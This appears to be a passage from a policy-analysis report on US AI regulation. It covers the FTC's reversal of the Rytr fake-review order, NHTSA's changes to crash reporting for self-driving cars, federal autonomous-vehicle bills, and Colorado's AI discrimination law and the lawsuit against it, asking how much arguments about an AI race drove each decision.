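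The FTC Act allows the agency to reopen an order when facts or law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. The agency's view of the case had changed since 2024, but the commissioners relied on the public interest alone, so they did not have to show a change in facts or law. Normally the FTC must first explain its plans to the company and give it 30 days to answer. Rytr waived that right and agreed to the cancellation.

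The commissioners then listed three situations in which courts and the FTC have held a supplier liable for other people's deception, and found that Rytr fitted none of them.

| When the supplier is liable | Earlier example | The FTC's view of Rytr in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | A supplier's misleading list price, which retailers repeated to shoppers | Rytr wrote no deceptive marketing itself |
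| Its product is inherently deceptive | Punch boards made for illegal lotteries | Customers could use the tool to draft honest reviews |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break Section 5 | A clockmaker whose licensee passed off other clocks under its name | The 2024 complaint contained no allegation that Rytr knew of unlawful use, or that anyone published the reviews |

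On unfairness, the commissioners found no facts in the complaint that made substantial injury likely, and no evidence for the claim that the tool lacked legitimate uses. They reasoned that saving people time is a benefit.

The reversal is more convincing on the charge of supplying the means of deception than on the unfairness charge. In early 2024 the FTC dropped a similar provision from a rule against impersonating businesses and government, after commenters warned that it would impose strict liability on unwitting suppliers. It then proposed a version that required knowledge. The unfairness charge is a closer call. The Act covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the FTC did not strictly need to show that a review had been published, and 83,000 reviews of moving services are hard to explain as help with drafting. The commissioners also wrote that the complaint acknowledged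 the tool's use for an "editable first draft" of a review. The paragraph they cite says only that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and the idea of a first draft comes from the dissents.

Finally, the FTC weighed the need to change the order against the need to keep it. It could not conceive of any need to keep an order that it believed rested on no violation, and it said the order burdened innovation in a "nascent" industry. It did not estimate that burden for Rytr or anyone else.

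### How much the competitiveness argument did

As in *Losee* and in Hangzhou, the competitiveness argument is part of the FTC's operative reasons, but it depends on the legal finding. The commissioners wrote twice that the order unduly burdened innovation *because* Rytr had not broken the law. If an order brings no benefit, any burden is undue. The commissioners' published reasoning would not have justified cancelling an order against a company that had broken Section 5.

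Two other facts suggest that the legal objection mattered most. Ferguson and Holyoak made it in September 2024, ten months before the Action Plan. They also did not object to AI cases in general. The Rytr case was part of a sweep called Operation AI Comply. In the FTC's announcement of the sweep (2024), the then chair, Lina Khan, said that "using AI tools to trick, mislead, or defraud people is illegal". According to the legal commentary *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position*, Rytr was the only case in the sweep that the commissioners did not authorise unanimously. Ferguson supported the action against DoNotPay, which had misled customers about what its AI could do, and the 2025 order cites that case as an example of enforcement that will continue.

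Still, the legal objection was always somewhat tied to a view of what the industry needs. Ferguson also wrote in 2024 that the case risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", and he credited America's commercial power partly to its "tolerant attitude toward innovation and new industry". A commissioner who believes this may demand more proof that an injury is likely. As with Commissioner Earl's view of factories, outsiders cannot measure the influence of that belief.

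The Action Plan probably had more effect on the FTC's decision to reopen the Rytr order than on its decision to abandon the theory behind it. A new majority could have left the order alone and brought no more cases like it. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that in the past 25 years the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify it. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* counts more reopenings in 2025 than in any earlier year. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Rytr decision was the first under the Plan, so this FTC was evidently willing to reopen orders for other reasons too. It would very likely have abandoned the theory without the Plan, and might have cancelled the order as well.

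The commissioners argued that the industry is young but, like the judges in Hangzhou, did not say when it would stop being young. Their reasoning does not rely on the "race" mentioned in the opening lines. They named no foreign competitor and did not explain how a ban on one company's review tool would help one. Section 5 applies equally to a foreign company that sells such a tool to Americans.

### What critics say

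Posting fake reviews is still illegal, and on the day the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of its rule on consumer reviews. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America therefore went too far when he called the decision "a green light for scammers" in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the change as a move from policing the technology to policing the people who publish the reviews.

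The move makes enforcement harder, however. The FTC could stop Rytr's tool with one order, but it would have to find the hundreds of heavy users one by one, and most of what they write looks like any other review. The move therefore eases the rules for the developer, even though its customers' duty is as strict as before.

Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers concede that the 2024 theory was ambitious, which made the case easier to attack. They worry more about the precedent, because if each new majority cancels the last one's settlements, companies cannot rely on any of them and the agency's independence erodes further. Holyoak complained in 2024 that the FTC was using settlements to advance theories a court would probably reject. Because Rytr settled and then agreed to the cancellation, no court has tested either majority's reading of the law.

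### When knowledge of misuse still creates liability

A developer whose customers misuse its tool can still be liable under the 2025 order if it knows, or has reason to know, what they are doing. The clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* (1963) lost because it knew its licensee was deceiving buyers and did nothing. Ferguson's dissent also draws on *Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that makers of file-sharing software could be liable for copyright infringement because they had distributed it to promote infringement. Rytr would therefore have risked liability if it had kept serving a customer after a review site sent it a list of fake reviews traced to that customer's account, or if it had advertised the tool to sellers as a source of fake praise.

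It is hard to say what a company's own records give it "reason to know". Rytr's records showed the 39,200 reviews for replica goods, but the FTC treated such volumes as insufficient without an allegation that Rytr knew the reviews were unlawful or published. On that reading, a developer that checks accounts for abuse gains knowledge that can make it liable, so it is legally safer not to look at what its heaviest users are doing. A broader reading of "reason to know" would remove much of this incentive. Ferguson's wording varies. He first accepts "reason to know", but ends by requiring proof that the defendant "knew" it was taking part in someone else's violation. The 2025 order keeps "reason to know". The Hangzhou court was stricter with the Ultraman platform, holding that it should have foreseen infringement from an add-on it had promoted.

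### Later reviews and the 2026 policy statement

The Rytr order seems to be the only AI order that the FTC has reopened under the Action Plan. But the Plan also covered the agency's investigations, as Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains, and when staff close an investigation, there may be no public record of it. A count of cancelled orders could therefore miss much of the Plan's effect.

The FTC has extended its reach in other respects. *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, contrasts the Rytr dissent with the agency's newer position that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The two positions are compatible if the law treats an agent's conduct as the company's own, because Rytr's subscribers were independent people, so their conduct was not Rytr's.

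On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems, as required by a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws such as Colorado's duty of reasonable care. Under the proposal, a company that steers its system's outputs away from what users expect is likely to be deceiving them unless it adds adequate disclaimers. Companies would thus mainly have a duty to disclose. The FTC (2026) said the final policy would advance the president's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". It was now using the competitiveness argument, which had helped to remove a duty from Rytr, to support a new federal duty on AI companies, though one meant to displace state duties. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the proposal extends the law of deception from advertising claims to the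 design of models.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in its comments that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws (EPIC, 2026). Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal does not identify one deceived consumer. The FTC had concluded that the Rytr complaint failed for the same reason. A policy statement needs less proof than a complaint because it accuses no one, but a case brought under it would face the test that the FTC applied to Rytr. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not published a final version by the autumn.

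## US crash reporting for self-driving cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency within the US Department of Transportation, requires companies that build AI systems for cars to report crashes. On 24 April 2025 it shortened the list of crashes they have to report and gave them more time to report the worst ones. The department's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025), quotes Duffy as saying that the country is "in a race with China to out-innovate".

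### Why the companies must report crashes

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order binds only the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators it names, and it covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must always watch the road. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Robotaxis usually run at Level 4, where nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

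The order requires companies to report crashes, and NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, which companies must correct through a recall. If a car on driver assistance hits a parked fire engine at night, the driver may be at fault. But six such crashes in the same model would suggest that the software fails to recognise parked fire engines, and NHTSA could open an investigation.

Older reporting rules made such a pattern hard to spot. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies filed those reports only quarterly, did not identify the cars that had these systems, and could leave out a death unless someone had already made a claim or alleged a defect. NHTSA wrote in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) that the search for defects "should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur".

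### The 2023 and 2025 versions

The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Under both versions, a crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
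| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside cars | Same deadlines, even if the person only influenced the crash | Within five days, and only if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away with none of the above | Within five days | Within five days for automated systems; no report for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated vehicles | All of them, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
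| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One report, unless another company has materially different information |
| A month with nothing to report | The company confirms this | No report |
| Maximum fine | $26,315 per violation per day, up to $131,564,183 | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 |

Both fines rose by 5.9 per cent, which looks like an adjustment for inflation.

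Suppose a car using a Level 2 system drifts out of its lane and hits a concrete barrier. The crash breaks a front wheel and the car is towed away, but the air bags don't deploy and the driver is unhurt. If the manufacturer learned of the crash on 3 March, the 2023 version would have required a report by 8 March. The 2025 version requires no report, even if twenty more of the manufacturer's cars hit barriers in this way. If the car were a robotaxi, the deadline would be 8 March under both versions.

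Now suppose the car hit the barrier because it steered away from a cyclist, who was not hit. The 2023 version would have required a report by 4 March and an update on 13 March, because the cyclist influenced the crash. Under the current version, a cyclist's involvement counts only if the cyclist is struck, so the manufacturer again has nothing to file.

NHTSA wanted the $1,000 threshold to filter out crashes in which another car hits a stationary robotaxi, but the wording also excludes crashes in which a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind, if the damage is small. Such exclusions may be rare. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), points out that even a minor bump can cost more than $1,000 on a car full of sensors.

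### How many reports disappeared

The two existing counts of Level 2 tow-aways with no other reporting trigger cover past crashes. NHTSA said these made up 8 per cent of all crashes reported under the old criteria, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules*. *Tesla won’t have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found 240 such crashes among Tesla's 2,030 reports, or 12 per cent. Tesla had filed about 86 per cent of the driver-assistance reports since 2021, so it gained most from the change.

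The two percentages have different bases, so they don't contradict each other. Both may be too low, because the database column on towing is mostly blank. Neither includes the reports lost through the narrower rule on pedestrians and cyclists.

Later totals will not settle the matter, because the number of cars with these systems is growing quickly. The Alliance reports that Level 2 steering assistance was available in about half of new vehicles for model year 2025. It also cites NHTSA's forecast of 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, about six times the yearly average up to April 2025, so the total could rise steeply even under the narrower rule. NHTSA also now charts crashes by the system that was running rather than the system installed in the car, so its charts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

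### Less paperwork or a race with China?

The order does not mention China. NHTSA wrote in the order that the new requirements "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". The agency's supporting statement explains most of the changes convincingly. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies contacted the agency directly about serious crashes anyway. Duplicate reports gave investigators little information and sometimes confused them. The changes seem to be real simplifications, and an agency in a country with no foreign rivals could have made them for the same reasons.

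Ending the tow-away reports is harder to justify, because NHTSA no longer gets the information they contained. The agency's general explanation is that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations. This would be more persuasive with a figure for how often a tow-away had led to an investigation. NHTSA also argues that automated vehicles need wider reporting than Level 2 systems because they drive without human help. But in 2023 it named drivers' over-reliance on Level 2 systems as a possible safety defect. A typical example is a car that drifts into a barrier while its driver looks at a phone.

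The change also saved little work, though Duffy linked it to a race between countries. NHTSA estimates that yearly paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The difference equals about six full-time jobs across the whole industry, and part of it comes from better estimates and more experienced staff. The Alliance says that NHTSA underestimates the work, since companies must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. If the Alliance is right, dropping tow-aways saved companies little, because they still have to check. The order also binds Chinese companies, including Pony.ai and DiDi's US research arm, which are on the 2025 list, so the duty gave them no advantage on American roads.

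The rivalry version of the competitiveness argument appears in the announcement but not in the operative reasons, and NHTSA would probably have made most of the changes without it. The argument may have influenced the timing, since the revision was among the first actions under Duffy's Automated Vehicle Framework, whose three principles are to prioritise safety, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. The agency also had other ways of learning about the industry's experience. Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed the 2025 order, appears on the 2023 list of reporting companies as general counsel of Motional, a developer of driverless cars.

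NHTSA's amendment moved the end of the reporting duty from April 2026 to April 2028, because each version of the order lasts three years from its date of issue. Some people had expected the agency to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

In May 2026 NHTSA refused the Alliance's request to end Level 2 reporting altogether. The Alliance's letter had called a path to market for these vehicles essential to "American competitiveness and national security". In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations, and it announced plans to turn the reporting order into a regulation. It also rejected proposals for stricter reporting, such as a duty to report near misses, partly because they would add to the reporting burden. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department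 Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* had argued in 2025 that the department's priority should be to strengthen the programme.

### Exemptions from vehicle standards, and new standards

The framework's other early action was to open NHTSA's quick exemption programme for automated vehicles to those built in the US. The programme exempts vehicles from the federal vehicle standards, which assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals. It had covered only imports, so a company that built a driverless shuttle in Ohio faced a slower procedure than one that built it in France.

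The competitiveness argument is strongest here, because the old programme did put domestic manufacturers at a disadvantage. It justifies applying the same rule to domestic manufacturers and importers, but not making that rule lenient. NHTSA could also have treated them equally by ending the quick procedure for imports.

More exemptions followed. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles with higher levels of automation. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the proposal as part of the administration's effort to speed up American development. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports a simpler application for another exemption, along with an interim rule that lets vehicles qualify even if they were built before the exemption took effect. Removing the pedal requirement has little effect on safety when no one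 will press the pedal. An exemption for a vehicle that people sometimes drive themselves would need more scrutiny.

NHTSA has also begun work on stricter duties. Holland & Knight describes a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop the first national performance standard for automated vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July the administration was preparing new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September 2026, promises both American leadership and the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles, but Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no binding obligations.

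### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. Its purpose clause lists "continued United States leadership in the global automotive and autonomous driving sector" first, ahead of road safety and American jobs (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026).

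Even so, the bill would create a new safety duty. A manufacturer could not sell an automated vehicle without a safety case, which is a file of claims, arguments and evidence that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. For a robotaxi, the file would describe the sensors and brakes, the streets and weather the car can handle, and how it responds to pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews. But the manufacturer would judge its own file, and NHTSA would see it only on request.

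In exchange, states could no longer ban the manufacture or sale of a vehicle that has a safety case, or demand their own crash reports. They would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections and insurance rules. It is less clear whether they could still require a permit before a company runs robotaxis, because the text is about making and selling vehicles.

For automated vehicles, the bill would replace NHTSA's order with a national database of serious crashes, including tow-aways. Companies would have at least 30 days after a crash to report it, instead of the current five days after learning of it, and would no longer have to report minor damage. But they would also have to report their mileage every quarter for five years, so anyone could calculate their crashes per mile. Level 2 cars would stay under the existing order.

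The bill preserves liability under common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue. A company that complied with the safety-case rules could still lose in court, just as the owners of inspected steamboats could after *Swarthout*. The bill may not protect every lawsuit, however. The existing vehicle safety statute has a similar clause, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit because it conflicted with a federal rule on air bags and other restraints.

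A subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Opponents worried about the limits on states and about too little data. By June the parties on the full committee had still not agreed, and the bill has gone no further.

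### Would driverless cars save lives?

Supporters of the bill argue from both competitiveness and safety. Hilary Cain of the Alliance said that automated vehicles will reduce crashes and that "America must lead". Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said the vehicles could save lives by reducing human error, which causes most crashes (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). More than 100 people die on American roads every day. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a duty that delays them by a year leads to more deaths, and a lighter duty could both improve safety and help the industry.

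Humans cause most crashes, but software might not cause fewer, because it can fail in ways that people do not. Testing this requires comparing crashes per mile on similar roads, and NHTSA's reports lack mileage, as the Alliance itself complains. The quarterly figures in the SELF DRIVE Act would help test the industry's main argument, but they would come only after the limits on states had taken effect.

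Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accepts that the technology could make roads safer, but testified that carmakers have typically charged extra for life-saving technology until regulators required it (Brooks 2026). He had "grave concerns" about the extent of federal authority in the bill, and objected at the hearing that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Representative Lori Trahan wanted more data on unexpected stops. Some Waymo robotaxis had stopped and blocked traffic during a San Francisco blackout that put traffic lights out. Neither NHTSA's order nor the bill's crash database would capture a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything, because it has not crashed.

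### Driverless trucks and the duties of a human driver

A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a five-year, $580 billion transport funding package that includes rules for driverless trucks and other large commercial vehicles. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. (The alert by Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, has a premature title, since only the committee had voted.)

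Under the bill, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck must normally take on a human driver's duties while the truck is driving itself. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* concludes that the law would treat the manufacturer as the driver for liability purposes. If a driverless truck ran into the back of a family's car, the family might need experts to find the software flaw in an ordinary product claim. If the manufacturer owed a driver's duties, they could probably argue that a careful driver would have kept a safe distance. Liability would still depend on fault, but fault would be much easier to prove. The bill leaves existing strict liability and common-law defences untouched.

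The trucking bill also requires a more demanding safety case than the SELF DRIVE Act, because the manufacturer must show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would need a human on board. The bill would make crash reporting for commercial vehicles permanent. It would also leave states more freedom than the SELF DRIVE Act would, by extending a little-used procedure that lets federal officials override particular state truck rules.

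Concern about foreign rivals may have led to two restrictions here, neither of which would lighten a manufacturer's safety duty. Remote drivers and dispatchers would have to work in the United States, and recipients of federal transport money could not buy lidar, the laser sensors that many automated vehicles use, from "countries of concern".

Neither bill is law, and both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, reports that the full House never debated or voted on the BUILD America 250 Act and is unlikely to do so in the time left. The Democrats take control of the House in January. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transport committee, has said the committee will not start from scratch, so the truck rules could return in the next bill. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats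 to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that campaigners want him to abandon the package, mostly because it favours highways over public transport, but also because they think it would weaken truck safety standards and speed up the release of untested vehicles.

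## Colorado's duty of reasonable care and the federal lawsuit against it

A Colorado law passed in 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that their AI systems do not discriminate. The Trump administration attacked the law as an obstacle to winning a race with other countries. It opposed the law through an executive order and a lawsuit, rather than through a bill in Congress like the SELF DRIVE Act, which would limit what states can require of driverless cars. Colorado repealed the duty in May 2026, before it took effect, partly for reasons of its own.

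### What the 2024 law required

The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's job, home, loan, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI output as a substantial factor if it helped to make the decision and could change the outcome. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unintended differences in effect between groups, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

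Suppose a Denver warehouse company buys software that ranks job applicants and marks them down for gaps in their employment. Women who took time off to raise children end up near the bottom, though nobody intended this. The 2024 law required the software's developer to take reasonable care to find such a pattern. According to Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024), the developer also had to give customers the documents they needed to assess the software, and to tell them and the state attorney general about a known or foreseeable risk of discrimination within 90 days of learning of it. The warehouse company, as deployer, had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software every year, tell applicants that it used the software, and let rejected applicants appeal.

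The duty was fault-based, but only the attorney general could enforce it, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. Foley & Lardner's lawyers expected a developer that skipped the listed steps to struggle to prove reasonable care. The list therefore made the duty more definite than the words "reasonable care" alone would have.

### The governor's doubts

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in May 2024 with reservations. According to an article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, he was concerned about technology, competition and innovation in the state. He also objected that the law regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", and suggested that the federal government might be better placed to act. He and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned that a patchwork of state rules would make it harder to cultivate "a strong technology sector".

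Their warning makes two competitiveness arguments. The first is simplification, because complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with fifty. The second is that the law would help rivals, in this case other American states rather than China. Colorado's law gave those states little advantage, because a Texas developer selling to the Denver warehouse owed the same care as a Denver developer, and a company that moved to Austin would still owe it to its Colorado customers. A founder might still avoid Colorado for fear of what its legislature would do next. The patchwork of state laws was also mostly a prediction, because Colorado was the first state with a broad AI law and had no similar law to conflict with.

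The legislature tried to amend the law in its regular 2025 session and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, but lawmakers agreed only to move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In October 2025 Polis created a working group to find a compromise.

### The executive order and what its tools produced

While the group was meeting, on 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and says that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Colorado's was the only state AI law it singled out, on the grounds that the law might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

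Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, but a president cannot normally do this by executive order alone. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as the privacy lawyer Moriarty (2026) recalls in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The order therefore told federal agencies to use their existing powers.

The order required the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. She did so on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), which repeats the order's aim of global dominance. It is unclear what the task force has done since. The department joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April but did not tell reporters whether the task force was responsible, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge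 to Colorado AI law*. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the department's newer AI task force, which instead coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

The Commerce Department was due to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. It had not done so by 29 April, according to Cooper and colleagues, and the delay held up other parts of the order. States on the list were to lose access to some federal broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission was to start considering a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication. Agencies could also make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. Colorado seems to have faced only the threat of losing funding while it rewrote its law.

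The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, which the order also required, came nearly four months late, after Colorado had repealed the duty. In its announcement, the FTC accused Colorado of coercing companies into altering their models' output and said that such a law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation. Moriarty points out that this leaves open whether any state law does conflict. A company could have obeyed both the 2024 law and the FTC Act by telling users how it adjusted its system. The FTC relied on "obstacle" preemption, which overrides state laws that obstruct the purposes of a federal law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

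The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on subjects such as child safety. The administration released a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, but Congress had stalled by June, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026).

### From the March proposal to the new law

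The governor's working group published its proposal in mid-March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the proposal dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to the public. The governor's office said that industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 law. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side on 24 April. That day the parties, including Colorado, asked the court to suspend the case and enforcement of the law because the legislature might soon replace it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April, reasoning that a pause would save everyone costs and harm nobody, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. He did not rule on the constitutional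 claims.

State lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, at the start of May. The House approved it by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May, the legislature finished its work on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The law firm alert *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, 2026) says the legislature adopted the working group's proposal "nearly verbatim".

### The two laws compared

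The text of the new law is in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Any automated technology that materially influences such a decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for developers and deployers | None |
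| Testing | Risk-management programme and annual impact assessments by deployers | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, within 90 days | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Includes discrimination risks and everything needed for an impact assessment | Intended and known harmful uses, types of training data, limitations and instructions |
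| Notice to the person affected | Before and after the decision, in detail | A public notice beforehand; an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Challenge to the decision | Appeal | Correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Discrimination claims under other laws | No rule for dividing liability | Developer and deployer share liability according to fault |
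| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, normally after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |
| Start | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new law, the woman with the gap in her employment learns that software helped to reject her. She can ask which software was used and what kinds of data it used. Her right to correct data does not help, because the gap is real and the right does not cover scores or predictions. Her right to human review may help more. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider evidence such as her CV, and cannot simply default to the ranking.

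Under the new law, neither company has to check whether the software ranks women lower. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, but she rarely sees enough of the other applications to notice a pattern, so few victims would sue. The 2024 law addressed this problem by requiring the companies to check. The new law mainly requires disclosure, which is clearly a weaker duty.

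The new law is stricter in a few ways. It covers simple software that applies fixed rules, while the old law covered only systems that infer their outputs, as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. It voids any clause in the warehouse company's contract that makes the company pay for the developer's own discrimination. The developer also cannot avoid an anti-discrimination claim by showing that it obeyed the new law, but it is not liable when a customer uses the software for a purpose the developer never intended.

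Businesses had complained that they could not tell in advance what "reasonable care" meant. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's lawyers praise the new law for replacing vague standards with clear rules. They have a point, because a company can check whether it sent a notice, but may learn only in court whether it tested enough. But the 2024 law listed the main steps to take. Colorado could have kept the duty to test and reduced the uncertainty by promising not to penalize companies that took those steps.

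*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, criticises the repeal of the duty of care, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objects that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt. Hospitals and other health-care providers, for example, are exempt from most of the new duties unless they use the systems on their own staff or job applicants. The exemption for insurers matters less, because a separate Colorado law already regulates discrimination by their algorithms. EPIC correctly objects that individuals cannot sue under the new law, but they could not have sued under the old one either.

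### The constitutional claims and the AI race

xAI made six claims, which fall into four groups:

- **Free speech.** The law would compel xAI to express the state's views through its AI and would favour some viewpoints over others.
- **Interstate commerce.** Colorado would be regulating companies outside its borders and burdening trade between states.
- **Vagueness.** Key terms are too unclear for a company to know what the law forbids.
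- **Equal protection.** The law would treat people differently by race, sex and other protected characteristics.

The Justice Department argued only that the law violated equal protection, on two grounds. First, it said the law compels discrimination because a company worried about unequal effects will adjust its system by race or sex. Second, it objected to the 2024 law's exemption for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it called a licence to discriminate. Colorado could have met the second objection by deleting that clause, but the first challenged the duty of care itself, at least where it covered unintended effects.

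The first argument is open to challenge because a developer can often reduce an unequal effect without considering anyone's sex. The maker of the ranking software could stop counting employment gaps for men and women alike. That would make the rankings less accurate if gaps predict how well someone works in a warehouse, and the required assessments might have shown whether they do.

None of these claims depends on a race with China. Foreign competition has no bearing on whether the law violates equal protection, and a court cannot strike it down under that clause merely for slowing an industry. Economic cost matters most to xAI's commerce claim, but that claim concerns the cost to trade between American states. The executive order had listed interstate commerce and preemption as grounds for the task force to use, but the Justice Department raised neither, possibly because the court let it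 join the case under a statute for equal protection cases.

In the press release from the Justice Department (2026), Brett Shumate, who heads its Civil Division, said that "America's success in the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation and that laws like Colorado's threaten national and economic security. As with the crash-reporting order, the legal case rests on other grounds.

### Did federal pressure remove the duty?

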